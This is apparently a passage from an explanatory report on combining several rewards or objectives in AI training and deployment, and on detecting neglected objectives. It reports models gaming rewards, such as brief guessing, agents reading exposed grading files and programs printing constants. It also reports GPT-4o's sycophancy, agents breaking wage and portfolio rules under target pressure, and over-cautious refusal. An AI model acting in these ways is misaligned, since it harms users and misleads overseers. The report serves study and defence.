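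The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. It assumes that there is one prompt, each reward is either earned or not, guessing always earns the brevity reward, and the agent follows the average update instead of randomly sampled groups. The theorem also describes only where training ends. From one starting point, with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the takeover takes a million updates, so a real training run might stop long before then.

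The theorem does not cover unequal weights, for which Li and colleagues calculate the updates numerically. They take the case η = 0, where no answer can be both correct and brief. Without division by the standard deviation, training selects the action with the higher average reward, which is solving if the brevity weight is less than ρ times the correctness weight. Dividing by the standard deviation changes this threshold. The table gives the highest brevity weight, as a multiple of the correctness weight, at which the agent still learns to solve.

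| Success rate of solving (ρ) | Without the division | GRPO, agent mostly solves at the start | GRPO, agent mostly guesses at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

An agent trained with GRPO can still learn to solve easy problems when the weights give guessing a higher average reward. This happens at a success rate of 0.9 and a relative brevity weight of 0.95. In a group with seven correct answers and one brief guess, the guess gets an advantage of −2.65 even if its reward is only slightly lower.

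The opposite error occurs on hard problems. At a success rate of 0.2, the agent learned to guess even when brevity had a thousandth of the weight of correctness. Solving still earned 200 times more reward on average than guessing, so the weights did not cause that outcome.

The check for over-cautious robots also works for a collapse like this one. If the collapsed model earns more total reward than one that does the task properly, the weights favoured the collapse. If it earns less, the optimiser missed a better policy.

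### Collapse on maths and programming problems

Li and colleagues also trained language models. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, for 500 steps on hard maths problems. Each answer could have at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words). They gave one auxiliary reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens and another for negative final answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer, so the second reward imitates a flaw in a grading program. The table shows pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

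| Reward | 4B, brevity | 1.7B, brevity | 4B, negative answer | 1.7B, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Correctness 0.9, auxiliary 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Auxiliary counts only if correct | 0.581 | 0.453 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

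When trained with a brevity reward at either weight, the 4B model ended up writing answers that averaged nine tokens and consisted of an answer template with a guessed number. It solved fewer problems than when trained on correctness alone, but still more than the untrained model, whose answers averaged 497 tokens and probably often hit the length limit.

The tight token limit probably made collapse more likely. The untrained 4B model failed all four attempts on more than 92% of the held-out problems. If the training problems were about as hard, most groups early in training contained no correct answer, and GRPO erases the weight on brevity in such groups.

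To check whether the weights favoured these collapses, we can calculate each model's average reward under both sets of weights. The accuracy below is the share of individual answers that are correct, so it is lower than pass@4.

| 4B model trained on | Correct | Brief | Reward at equal weights | Reward at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.207 | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
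| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Brevity only if correct | 0.438 | 0.705 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Equal weights favoured the collapse, because the guessing model earns 0.60 and the model trained on correctness alone earns 0.35. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the guessing model earns only 0.28, compared with 0.47 for the correctness-only model, but training still produced a guesser. The 1.7B model with the negative-answer reward also collapsed at these weights, to a policy that earns 0.12 when 0.28 was available.

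Weight erasure is a plausible cause of the collapses that the weights did not favour, but the experiments do not isolate its effect because Li and colleagues tested Dr.GRPO only with equal weights. A direct test would be to train with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

A weight that is safe for one model may fail for another. With the negative-answer reward and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 4B model scored 0.616, close to its score under correctness-only training, while the 1.7B model collapsed to 0.040. The reason for the difference is unclear. The 4B model solved fewer problems at the start, but it may have learned to solve them before it learned the shortcut. For the 1.7B model, Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for correctness-only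 training.

Collapse can also happen late in training. For most of the run, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with equal weights on correctness and negative answers was as accurate as one trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy then dropped to 0.044, while the correctness-only model finished at 0.708.

Programming tasks gave similar results. When training gave equal weight to correctness and to running in under 60 milliseconds, the 4B model's pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.593 when training rewarded correctness alone. In another test, the speed reward required a program to finish within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The 1.7B model trained with this reward solved none of the held-out problems. One of its programs printed a constant without reading the input.

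Results on Llama models partly support the idea that collapse depends on a shortage of correct answers. The 8B model solved 55% of its easier problems before training, and with equal weights on correctness and brevity its accuracy stayed between 55% and 62%. However, the 3B model started at 50% and collapsed to between 26% and 29%, so a good starting accuracy does not always prevent collapse.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

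The last row of the first results table comes from a method that Li and colleagues call Trust-Anchored Gating. It pays for the auxiliary property only if the answer also earns the primary reward. If P is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 for a brief answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much brevity adds. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct brief answer 1. In a group without correct answers, every reward is 0 and GRPO makes no change, so the model cannot profit from brevity on problems it fails to solve.

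Li and colleagues prove that, in the guessing-and-solving model, the agent learns to solve under this reward from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as solving sometimes succeeds where guessing would not. In practice, the value of λ mattered little. On the 1.7B model, values from 0.25 to 4 gave accuracies between 0.254 and 0.282, compared with 0.310 when rewarding correctness alone.

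Gating still lowers performance. On the 4B model, it made answers 44% shorter than correctness-only training did, but pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581. The drop was larger on the two Llama models, where accuracy fell from 0.766 to 0.657 and 0.627. Gating also doesn't make wrong answers longer. On the 1.7B model, 39% of answers were brief and wrong even though such answers received no reward, perhaps because a model that learns to keep its correct answers short also shortens its wrong ones.

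Partial credit for correct long answers appears to be important. Li and colleagues also tried a reward given only for answers that were both correct and brief. The 4B model again collapsed to nine-token guesses, and 20.5% of its answers met both conditions. The gated model met both conditions 33.2% of the time, so it would have scored higher even under the stricter reward. Training must have missed this better policy, probably because correct long answers received no reward, so the model couldn't learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later.

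The method works only if one objective clearly takes priority. Suppose a developer wants a medical model to be correct and safe, and gives the safety reward only to correct answers. A dangerous wrong answer and a harmless wrong answer then both earn zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not handle several primary rewards. The method also needs an accurate primary reward, because if the grader accepts wrong answers, they can earn all the other rewards too.

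The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were synthetic, based on simple yes-or-no conditions that a model can meet without doing the task. The results are good evidence that gating stops this kind of shortcut, but weaker evidence about auxiliary rewards such as a graded score for tone, which may be hard to raise and may conflict with correctness in subtler ways.

If developers don't know which reward deserves priority, Li and colleagues suggest training the model briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes its behaviour least. The idea is that a reward with an easy shortcut pulls the model towards answers it would almost never have written before. The procedure picked correctness in every setting they tested, but developers would have picked that anyway. A reward can also change the model very little and still be a poor measure of what developers want.

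### Weights that change during training

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on maths with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, correct formatting and staying within a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy collapsed from 0.258 to 0.090 while the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973. Because the weights were equal, the combined gain of about 0.70 points in formatting and length outweighed the loss of about 0.17 in accuracy.

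Their remedy raises the weights of rewards that are doing badly. For each reward, the algorithm tracks a running average μ, a standard deviation σ and the latest change in the average, Δ. It then multiplies three factors:

- Shortfall: softplus(5 × (m − μ)), where m is the mean of the running averages of all the rewards. The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large x.
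- Volatility: 1 + σ/μ, which is large for a reward that varies a lot relative to its average.
- Progress: softplus(−5Δ), which is large when the reward is getting worse.

The algorithm finally rescales the products so that the weights average 1. At step 40 of the collapse, accuracy was 0.09 and the other two rewards averaged about 0.94. If the volatility and progress factors were equal for all three rewards, accuracy would get a weight of about 2.6 and the other two about 0.2 each.

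The table shows how the trained Qwen3-4B models did on three maths tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, accuracy weighted double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| More weight on fast-improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

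The adaptive weights scored 23 points higher than fixed equal weights on accuracy, but 24 points lower on format and 25 points lower on length. This is a worse result under the equal weighting that Yuan and colleagues started from. It is better only if accuracy matters more than the other two objectives. In maths it surely does, but then equal weights were a mistake, and doubling the relative weight of accuracy was not enough to correct it. A fairer comparison would also include fixed weights that favour accuracy more strongly, such as 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for format and length.

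Both the weights and the optimiser contributed to the low accuracy. With equal weights, the model with 37.5% accuracy scores higher overall than the untrained one because it gains so much on format and length. But two of the other models score higher on all three measures, so the equal-weight run did not reach the highest equally weighted score. This comparison is approximate because it uses test scores instead of training rewards.

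Equal weights don't always reduce accuracy. They raised it from 8.5 to 15.9 on DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker model. Adaptive weights raised it further, to 18.6, with almost the same format score as fixed weights (97.2 against 97.8). Adaptive weights also improved both correctness and citation quality for Qwen3-4B in a test on answering questions with citations. The choice of weights made little difference when the rewards were scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. The average was 79.5 with adaptive weights and 78.9 with fixed ones.

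The method gives more weight to rewards with low scores. That makes sense for accuracy in maths, but a reward may also be low because the objective is minor or impossible to achieve. Random noise in a reward can also raise its weight, through the volatility factor. Designers can multiply the adaptive weights by fixed priorities. When Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy double priority in this way, it reached 60.2, about the same as without the priorities.

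### Normalising each reward separately

Another remedy is MO-GRPO, the method that improved the Japanese translations of Ichihara and colleagues by standardising each reward before adding:

advantage = Σₖ (rₖ − meanₖ) / sdₖ

If the designer multiplies each standardised reward by a weight before adding the rewards together, the weight keeps its effect. Standardising would cancel a weight applied to the raw reward. In the group with no correct answers and four brief ones, correctness contributes nothing and the standardised brevity reward is +1 or −1. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, a tenth of those under ordinary GRPO.

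GDPO, a related method, also standardises each reward within its group, but then rescales the combined advantages across the batch of prompts. Brevity keeps its small influence as long as other prompts in the batch have correct answers. If almost none of the prompts do, the rescaling magnifies the brevity signal again.

Separate standardisation gives the rewards similar influence, but it does not determine how much influence each should have. In the group with one correct long answer and four brief wrong ones, equally weighted MO-GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.65 and each brief wrong answer +0.62. Ordinary GRPO with equal weights would give all five +0.77. MO-GRPO therefore favours the correct answer but still encourages the wrong ones. When Li and colleagues trained the 4B model with equally weighted MO-GRPO, it collapsed in both maths settings, with a pass@4 of 0.217 in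 the brevity setting and 0.021 in the negative-answer setting.

In experiments by Yuan and colleagues with equal weights on accuracy, format and length, GDPO reached a higher accuracy than GRPO (52.5 compared with 37.5), but their averages over the three measures were almost the same (74.9 and 75.4). PPO, an older method that uses a second network to predict the reward instead of comparing answers in a group, reached an accuracy of 54.3 but only 53.5 on format. The weights were identical in all three runs, so the choice of optimiser alone changed accuracy by up to 16.8 points.

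### Removing one reward and adding another

Collateral harm is harder to demonstrate in language models than in a warehouse robot, because one reward often measures several things. *SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to describe an image and then answer a question about it. The reward has terms for following the required output format (weight 0.5), the description (0.5) and the answer (1), and the training standardises each term separately.

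In Ma and colleagues' direct safety reward, a judge model rates each answer's usefulness u and risk h from 0 to 5, and the answer earns u × 0.35ʰ. A fully useful answer earns 5 points if it carries no risk, 1.75 at a risk of 1 and about 0.6 at a risk of 2. When they removed this reward, the average score fell by 6.5 points on five safety tests and by 1.3 points on six tests of image understanding. The drops were 5.3 and 1.7 points when the models answered without describing the image first.

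The loss of usefulness looks like collateral harm, but the evidence is weak. The removed reward contains a usefulness rating, so part of the loss could come directly from removing that rating. The drop is also about as large as the variation between training runs. Three runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the same six tests. A cleaner experiment would keep the usefulness rating and remove only the risk factor.

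Ma and colleagues also tried an ordinary weighted sum, which subtracts a multiple of the risk rating from the usefulness rating. It raised safety by a further 5.1 points when the models described the image first, but it lowered usefulness and increased refusals on the safety tests, from 55% to 63% on one of them. Refusals may have risen because the sum can score a refusal above a useful answer that carries some risk. A refusal with no useful content earns zero, while an answer with a usefulness of 4 and a risk of 2 earns −2 if risk has a weight of 3. Under the product, the same answer earns about 0.5 and beats the refusal.

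On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. A new reward contributed to the problem. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The warehouse robot's punctuality bonus weakened its speeding penalty in a similar way. OpenAI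 called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights or a comparison with a model trained without the new reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed.

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and released the model based on the other results.

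## Language-model agents told to balance several objectives

A developer can also describe several objectives in a prompt and have a trained language model pursue them. The model is no longer being trained, so there is no reward weight to set, but the agent may still pursue one objective too far or neglect another.

### Two quantities over 100 steps

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, on four tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, the model received the current numbers and its rewards as text and replied with one or two whole numbers.

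- One target: the agent keeps a bodily quantity near a target by deciding how much to eat, while random changes push the quantity up and down.
- Two targets: the agent does the same for two independent quantities, each with a target of 100 and an unlimited supply of food.
- Two harvests: the agent divides up to 10 units per step between two harvests. The more it has collected of one, the less it earns for the next unit, so it should keep the totals about equal.
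- Renewable food: the agent harvests potatoes, which regrow faster when more of them remain.

Haiku and GPT-4o mini mostly succeeded with one target, but with two targets, both let one quantity rise far above its target. In the harvest task, both frequently put everything into one harvest. Haiku took too many potatoes for the stock to regrow well, while GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum and then took too few.

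Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rate, and some runs stayed balanced to the end. They print excerpts from runs that failed, including these five:

| Task | Model | When the failure began | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 8, and almost continuous from step 31 | 3 and 10,978 above target |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | 5 and 227 above target |
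| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 67, after an earlier excess | 3 and 131 above target |
| Two harvests | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Everything into one harvest from step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| Two harvests, with a hint to balance | GPT-4o mini | Everything into one harvest from step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

Haiku kept adding to the larger harvest for 90 steps. If the reward for each harvest were the logarithm of its total, the next unit of the smaller harvest would have earned Haiku seven times as much as the next unit of the larger one.

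In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that models that fail this way usually do not recover. They also stress that the failures follow a period of success, so a short test could miss them. The runs with two targets fit that pattern, but both harvest runs in the table collapsed within 11 steps.

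The runs with two targets show over-focus more clearly than neglect. Pihlakas and colleagues say a model neglects a quantity when it stops correcting that quantity's random changes. Models sometimes did this, once with both quantities, but in all three runs in the table the other quantity ended within 5 units of its target.

### Explanations for the runaway runs

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that language models revert to maximising one objective without limit, even if they appear to balance several. They suggest this may happen because developers train models on weighted sums. Their 2026 revision is more cautious and presents the results as evidence about behaviour, not about its mechanism.

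A weighted sum alone would not explain the runs with two targets. If each reward peaks at its target and the quantities are independent, any positive weights favour keeping both on target. The hypothesis therefore also requires that training rewarded increases in some quantities without limit, and that the models carried the resulting behaviour over to this task. The behaviour did not increase the rewards the models saw, because those fell as a quantity moved away from its target.

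The most extreme run also doesn't look much like maximisation. Food was unlimited, so a maximiser could have requested a million units at once. Instead, GPT-4o mini mostly raised its request by five units at a time, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99.

In the printed steps from this run, from step 8 onward, the model gave the first quantity a few units and the second nothing whenever the first was below its target. Otherwise, it added to the second, however high it already was. Earlier in the run, it had correctly answered "0, 0" when both quantities were above target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose mention that models may have trouble waiting and doing nothing, although both models managed it with one target.

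Another explanation is that the models copied patterns in their own earlier answers. In the harvest run with the hint, GPT-4o mini divided its ten units 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on to 0 and 10. In the potato task it ended up repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 even though the stock stayed at its maximum. Copying explains these sequences better than maximisation does. A revised abstract of *BioBlue* favours this explanation but leaves open why runaway behaviour appears only with several objectives, even though the models also had a history of earlier answers in the one-target task. Researchers could test the explanation by removing the history, since the current state was enough to choose a good action.

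The bare text format may have contributed to the failures, because the prompts called for numbers and did not encourage the models to reason in writing. The format cannot be the whole cause, since the one-target task used almost the same one. But adding a second objective also adds a second number to track, and the experiments do not separate these two effects. A useful control would be to show the model two quantities and ask it to regulate only one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose can rule out context-window overflow, because the text was still far from filling the models' windows.

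Unclear instructions explain part of the harvest result. The original prompt described diminishing returns but did not say that the agent should therefore balance its totals. According to the project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, Haiku failed with that prompt but mostly succeeded once the researchers added that instruction, while GPT-4o mini still sometimes failed. Unclear wording is less likely to explain the failures in the two-target task, because the models began by acting correctly, but nobody tested a clearer prompt for that task.

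### Operational goals against harm

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on single decisions. In one scenario, a model manages a farm and has to maximise crop yield. It chooses between an option that meets the goal but causes minor injuries to workers and a safe option that misses it.

The benchmark has 1,428 scenarios that involve harm to people and 1,012 in which the same kind of choice damages only cheap, replaceable objects, such as furniture. A model that sacrifices its goal to protect these objects is too cautious. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is low if either is low.

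| Model | Avoided harm to people | Met the goal at the cost of objects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 98% | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 97% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 |

The two Qwen models and GPT-4o erred towards harm, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 erred towards caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best combined score but avoided harm to people in only 56% of cases.

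The models traded the two objectives off against each other, and some gave little weight to avoiding harm. When Simhi and colleagues asked how harmful the options were, the models' answers agreed with human judgements. Every model also avoided harm more often when it affected 15% of people than when it affected 5%. The weight given to harm also depended on wording, since a prompt that stressed the importance of the goal reduced harm avoidance in some models by at least ten percentage points.

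The combined score makes its own debatable trade-off. It treats protecting furniture as a fault as serious as injuring people, so GPT-4o scores far above Claude Sonnet 4. A hospital would probably prefer Claude Sonnet 4, which avoids harm to patients 96% of the time, so the first two columns are more useful than the score. The forced choice also rules out steps a sensible manager might take first, such as looking for a third option.

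### Economic targets against rules

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduces EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which an agent trades, sets wages or prices, or advises customers. Because the agent acts through software tools, the benchmark can check its actions directly against numerical rules, such as the legal minimum wage. Other cases involve deception, discrimination or misuse of private data.

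Across eight models, the share of actions that broke a rule ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Violations were most common when the agent's target conflicted directly with a limit. Excluding the small Qwen model, the average violation rate was 35.3% in the wage scenario and 46.2% in the online-platform scenario, where agents had to raise revenue under a price ceiling.

Ling and colleagues also varied the source of the pressure. When an agent had only a performance target, and nobody asked it to break a rule, violation rates ranged from 10.1% to 29.5%. For six of the eight models, an explicit request from the user made violations more common. Ling and colleagues emphasise an exception involving a limit on how much of a portfolio may go into one asset. With only a target for returns, two models broke the limit in 92% and 94% of their actions, but none of the eight broke it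 when a user asked them to. The request may have drawn attention to the limit. A developer who tests only whether an agent refuses improper requests would miss this kind of neglect.

In a longer test, agents with a memory of earlier decisions worked through 30 periods, and their performance target became harder every ten periods. In matched control runs, the target did not change.

| Share of actions that broke the rule | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
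|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio limit, average of eight models | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Portfolio limit, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimum wage, average of eight models | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Minimum wage, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The control runs had no violations, so the harder targets caused the change, not 30 periods of repetition alone. The change was abrupt partly by design. In the wage scenario, the last target wage was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320, so an agent had to miss the target or break the law. Five models paid the illegal wage in at least some of the final periods, and three never did.

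Good results on single decisions did not predict these outcomes. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 each broke a rule in only 0.3% of the separate portfolio cases, yet both broke the portfolio limit in every action of the last ten periods. But both respected the minimum wage throughout, so whether an agent breaks one rule under pressure does not reliably predict whether it will break another.

EconSafeBench measures errors toward harm and is less suited to detecting excessive caution. Its violation rate excludes cases in which the agent took no action, and the benchmark has no counterpart to the furniture scenarios. An agent with a low violation rate may therefore be balancing its objectives well or avoiding difficult decisions.

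### Inferring reward weights from behaviour

These tests cannot establish that Claude Sonnet 4's developers gave harmlessness a large weight or that Qwen's developers gave it a small one, because the rewards used to train most of the models are not public. A cautious model may have learned caution from example answers, or from a harmlessness reward with a modest weight but a large effective weight. Prompts also change behaviour without any change in training, as the hint in the harvest task and the pressure to meet goals in the management scenarios show.

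Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that a 2022 Anthropic paper combined helpfulness and harmlessness linearly. That makes their hypothesis about weighted sums worth testing, but it doesn't show how Anthropic trained Haiku two years later, and it is no evidence about GPT-4o mini. The maths models that ended up guessing are better evidence about weights, because the researchers knew the rewards and could train the same model without the brevity term. A comparable test here would train two copies of an open model, one on unlimited rewards and one on rewards that peak at a target, and give both the task with two targets.

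### Revising instructions from reward alone

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes an experiment in which the rewards are known. The agent plays small grid games and sees one reward, while a hidden score also reflects safety. After each round of three attempts, a language model reviews the results and rewrites the agent's instructions. The network stays fixed, so the agent can carry lessons forward only through those instructions.

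In the Boat Race game, the agent should travel clockwise around a track. With its original instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every run, earning a visible reward of 10 and a hidden score of 20. When it revised its instructions using only the visible reward, two revisions reversed its direction in two of three runs. The median hidden score in the final round was −10, although the third run stayed at 20. Gemini 3 Flash had a higher median of 12, but its worst run scored −16.

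Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to a median of −5, so revising the instructions was a poor way to optimise even that reward. The agent gave up a policy that was better on both measures, so the missing safety information cannot fully explain the collapse.

A game about side effects is a clearer case of neglect. A box blocks the direct route to the goal, and pushing it into a corner is irreversible. The direct route has a visible score of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a detour has a score of 43 on both. The visible reward gives the box a weight of zero, and an agent that learned from this reward alone wrote a rule for itself never to move away from the goal. When Gallego added a warning after each dangerous step, without explaining the danger, Sonnet found the detour in most runs. With the same kind of warning, Sonnet also kept travelling clockwise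 in all three Boat Race runs.

Learning from reward alone sometimes helped. In a third game, an item on the direct route gives 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. With fixed instructions, Sonnet took the item and ended with a hidden score of −4. After revising its instructions based on the visible reward, it avoided the item and scored 44, because losing control had also reduced its visible reward.

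## Detecting a neglected objective and correcting the reward

In Gallego's games, a hidden score showed when an agent had become worse. Most designers have no such score, so they have to look for neglected objectives in other ways. The table lists six checks, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plot every objective separately during training | An objective that gets worse while the total rises | Anything the reward omits or measures wrongly |
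| Keep a measure of the true goal out of the reward | Harm that the reward does not register | Harm that this measure does not register either |
| Compare with a trusted earlier policy | New behaviour and lost performance | Faults the earlier policy already had |
| Look at the worst episodes as well as the average | Harm concentrated in a few episodes | Events too rare for the number of test runs |
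| Watch whole episodes | Unwanted ways of earning reward | Behaviour the reviewer never sees or fails to recognise |
| Repeat the checks when the model, training length or environment changes | Faults that appear late or only in stronger agents | Faults that appear after the last check |

### Reading a training log

Suppose the warehouse robot trains with the intended collision weight of 5 but a speeding weight of 0.05 instead of 1. This invented log shows its hourly averages. The reward does not include damaged parcels.

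| Updates | Deliveries | Speeding (minutes) | Collisions | Damaged parcels | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| 300 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 400 | 14 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
| 500 | 18 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 12.4 |

At 100 updates, the robot collides often because it can barely drive, not because it is neglecting an objective. At 200 and 300 updates, the robot never speeds, so the wrong weight has no effect and can't be detected from the log.

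At 400 updates, the total is 2.8 points higher, but the robot has begun to speed and its collisions have tripled. Its reward under the intended weights has dropped from 9.5 to 8.5. At 500 updates, the total has risen by only 0.1, so a designer who watches only the total would think training has levelled off. But speeding has tripled, collisions have more than tripled, and the intended reward is down to 1. The robot neglects the speed limit, and the extra collisions are collateral harm, because collisions were weighted correctly.

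As in a weight sweep, the plots should show each objective in its own units. In a chart of weighted terms, the speeding term would fall from 0 to −0.6 while the delivery term rose from 10 to 18, so the low weight would also make the neglect hard to see.

Summary statistics of the reward are a poor substitute for plotting each reward separately. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports that neither the average reward nor its standard deviation looked abnormal when the training of image generators on several rewards collapsed. A measure of how far the model had moved from a reference was no more reliable.

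### What the log cannot show

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple argument for keeping a measure outside the reward. It compares two hypothetical cases of training a language model with an automatic grader. In one, every answer the grader accepts is correct, and in the other, some accepted answers are wrong. With the same random choices, the model gets the same prompts, writes the same answers and earns the same rewards in both cases. The training records are identical, so no analysis of them can reveal whether the grader accepted wrong answers.

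A wrong weight is easier to detect than a missing objective because the log includes the neglected objective. But the designer still can't determine from the log how much speeding is too much. Counting damaged parcels helps, as long as the designer doesn't use the count to choose between dozens of candidate policies, which would make it another target to optimize.

Averages can also hide how harm is distributed. A rate of 0.3 collisions an hour could mean about one collision every three hours, or six collisions in one hour and none in the other nineteen. Even the worst hour in a test may not reveal rare accidents. If the robot has no serious accident in 300 hours, its true rate could still be as high as one in 100 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level.

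Watching episodes can reveal exploits that aren't visible in the numbers. Pan and colleagues rewarded some of their Riverraid agents for surviving as long as possible with little shooting. Some of these agents earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter language model, describes audits of complete task records. During training, agents could find answers in grading files exposed too early or look up the reference answers in public repositories, and checking only the final answers would have missed both.

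One clean result is not enough to rule out reward exploitation. *SimHack* (2026) presents 325 training runs on programming tasks, across 33 combinations of training settings. The model's initial tendency to exploit its reward did not by itself predict when exploitation would begin, because the settings and chance also mattered. For example, exploitation began earlier when the model wrote more answers per prompt.

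Designers can test their checks by deliberately introducing a fault. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known loopholes into text games so that a program can determine with certainty whether a model used them. The warehouse could deliberately train one robot with a speeding weight that is too low and see whether the reviewers notice.

### Polynomaly

Software can compare a policy with a trusted one to check it for problems. To test how well this works, Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly from their traffic and epidemic simulations. It has 74 policies across five tasks, and a detector has to identify the 38 problematic ones without access to the true reward. For each task, the detector gets a trusted policy, which is a small or medium-sized network whose true reward is acceptable but not the best possible.

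The detector runs the unknown policy several times. At regular intervals, it compares the probabilities that the two policies would give to each action in the current state. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which for a choice between separate actions is

H = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for an action, and the sum covers all actions. Suppose the trusted policy would tighten the epidemic rules with probability 0.1, keep them with probability 0.8 and relax them with probability 0.1. If the unknown policy's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. An alternative, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far each set of probabilities is from the average of the two. The detector then scores the policy by the mean of these distances over the run, or by their range, which is the largest minus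 the smallest.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%.

| Task | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
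| Highway merge, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The two means did best on wrong weights, while the range did best on wrong concepts. This may be because a policy that always differs slightly from normal behaviour has a high mean distance, whereas one that departs sharply for a short time has a large range. A designer who doesn't know which fault to expect can't tell which detector to use.

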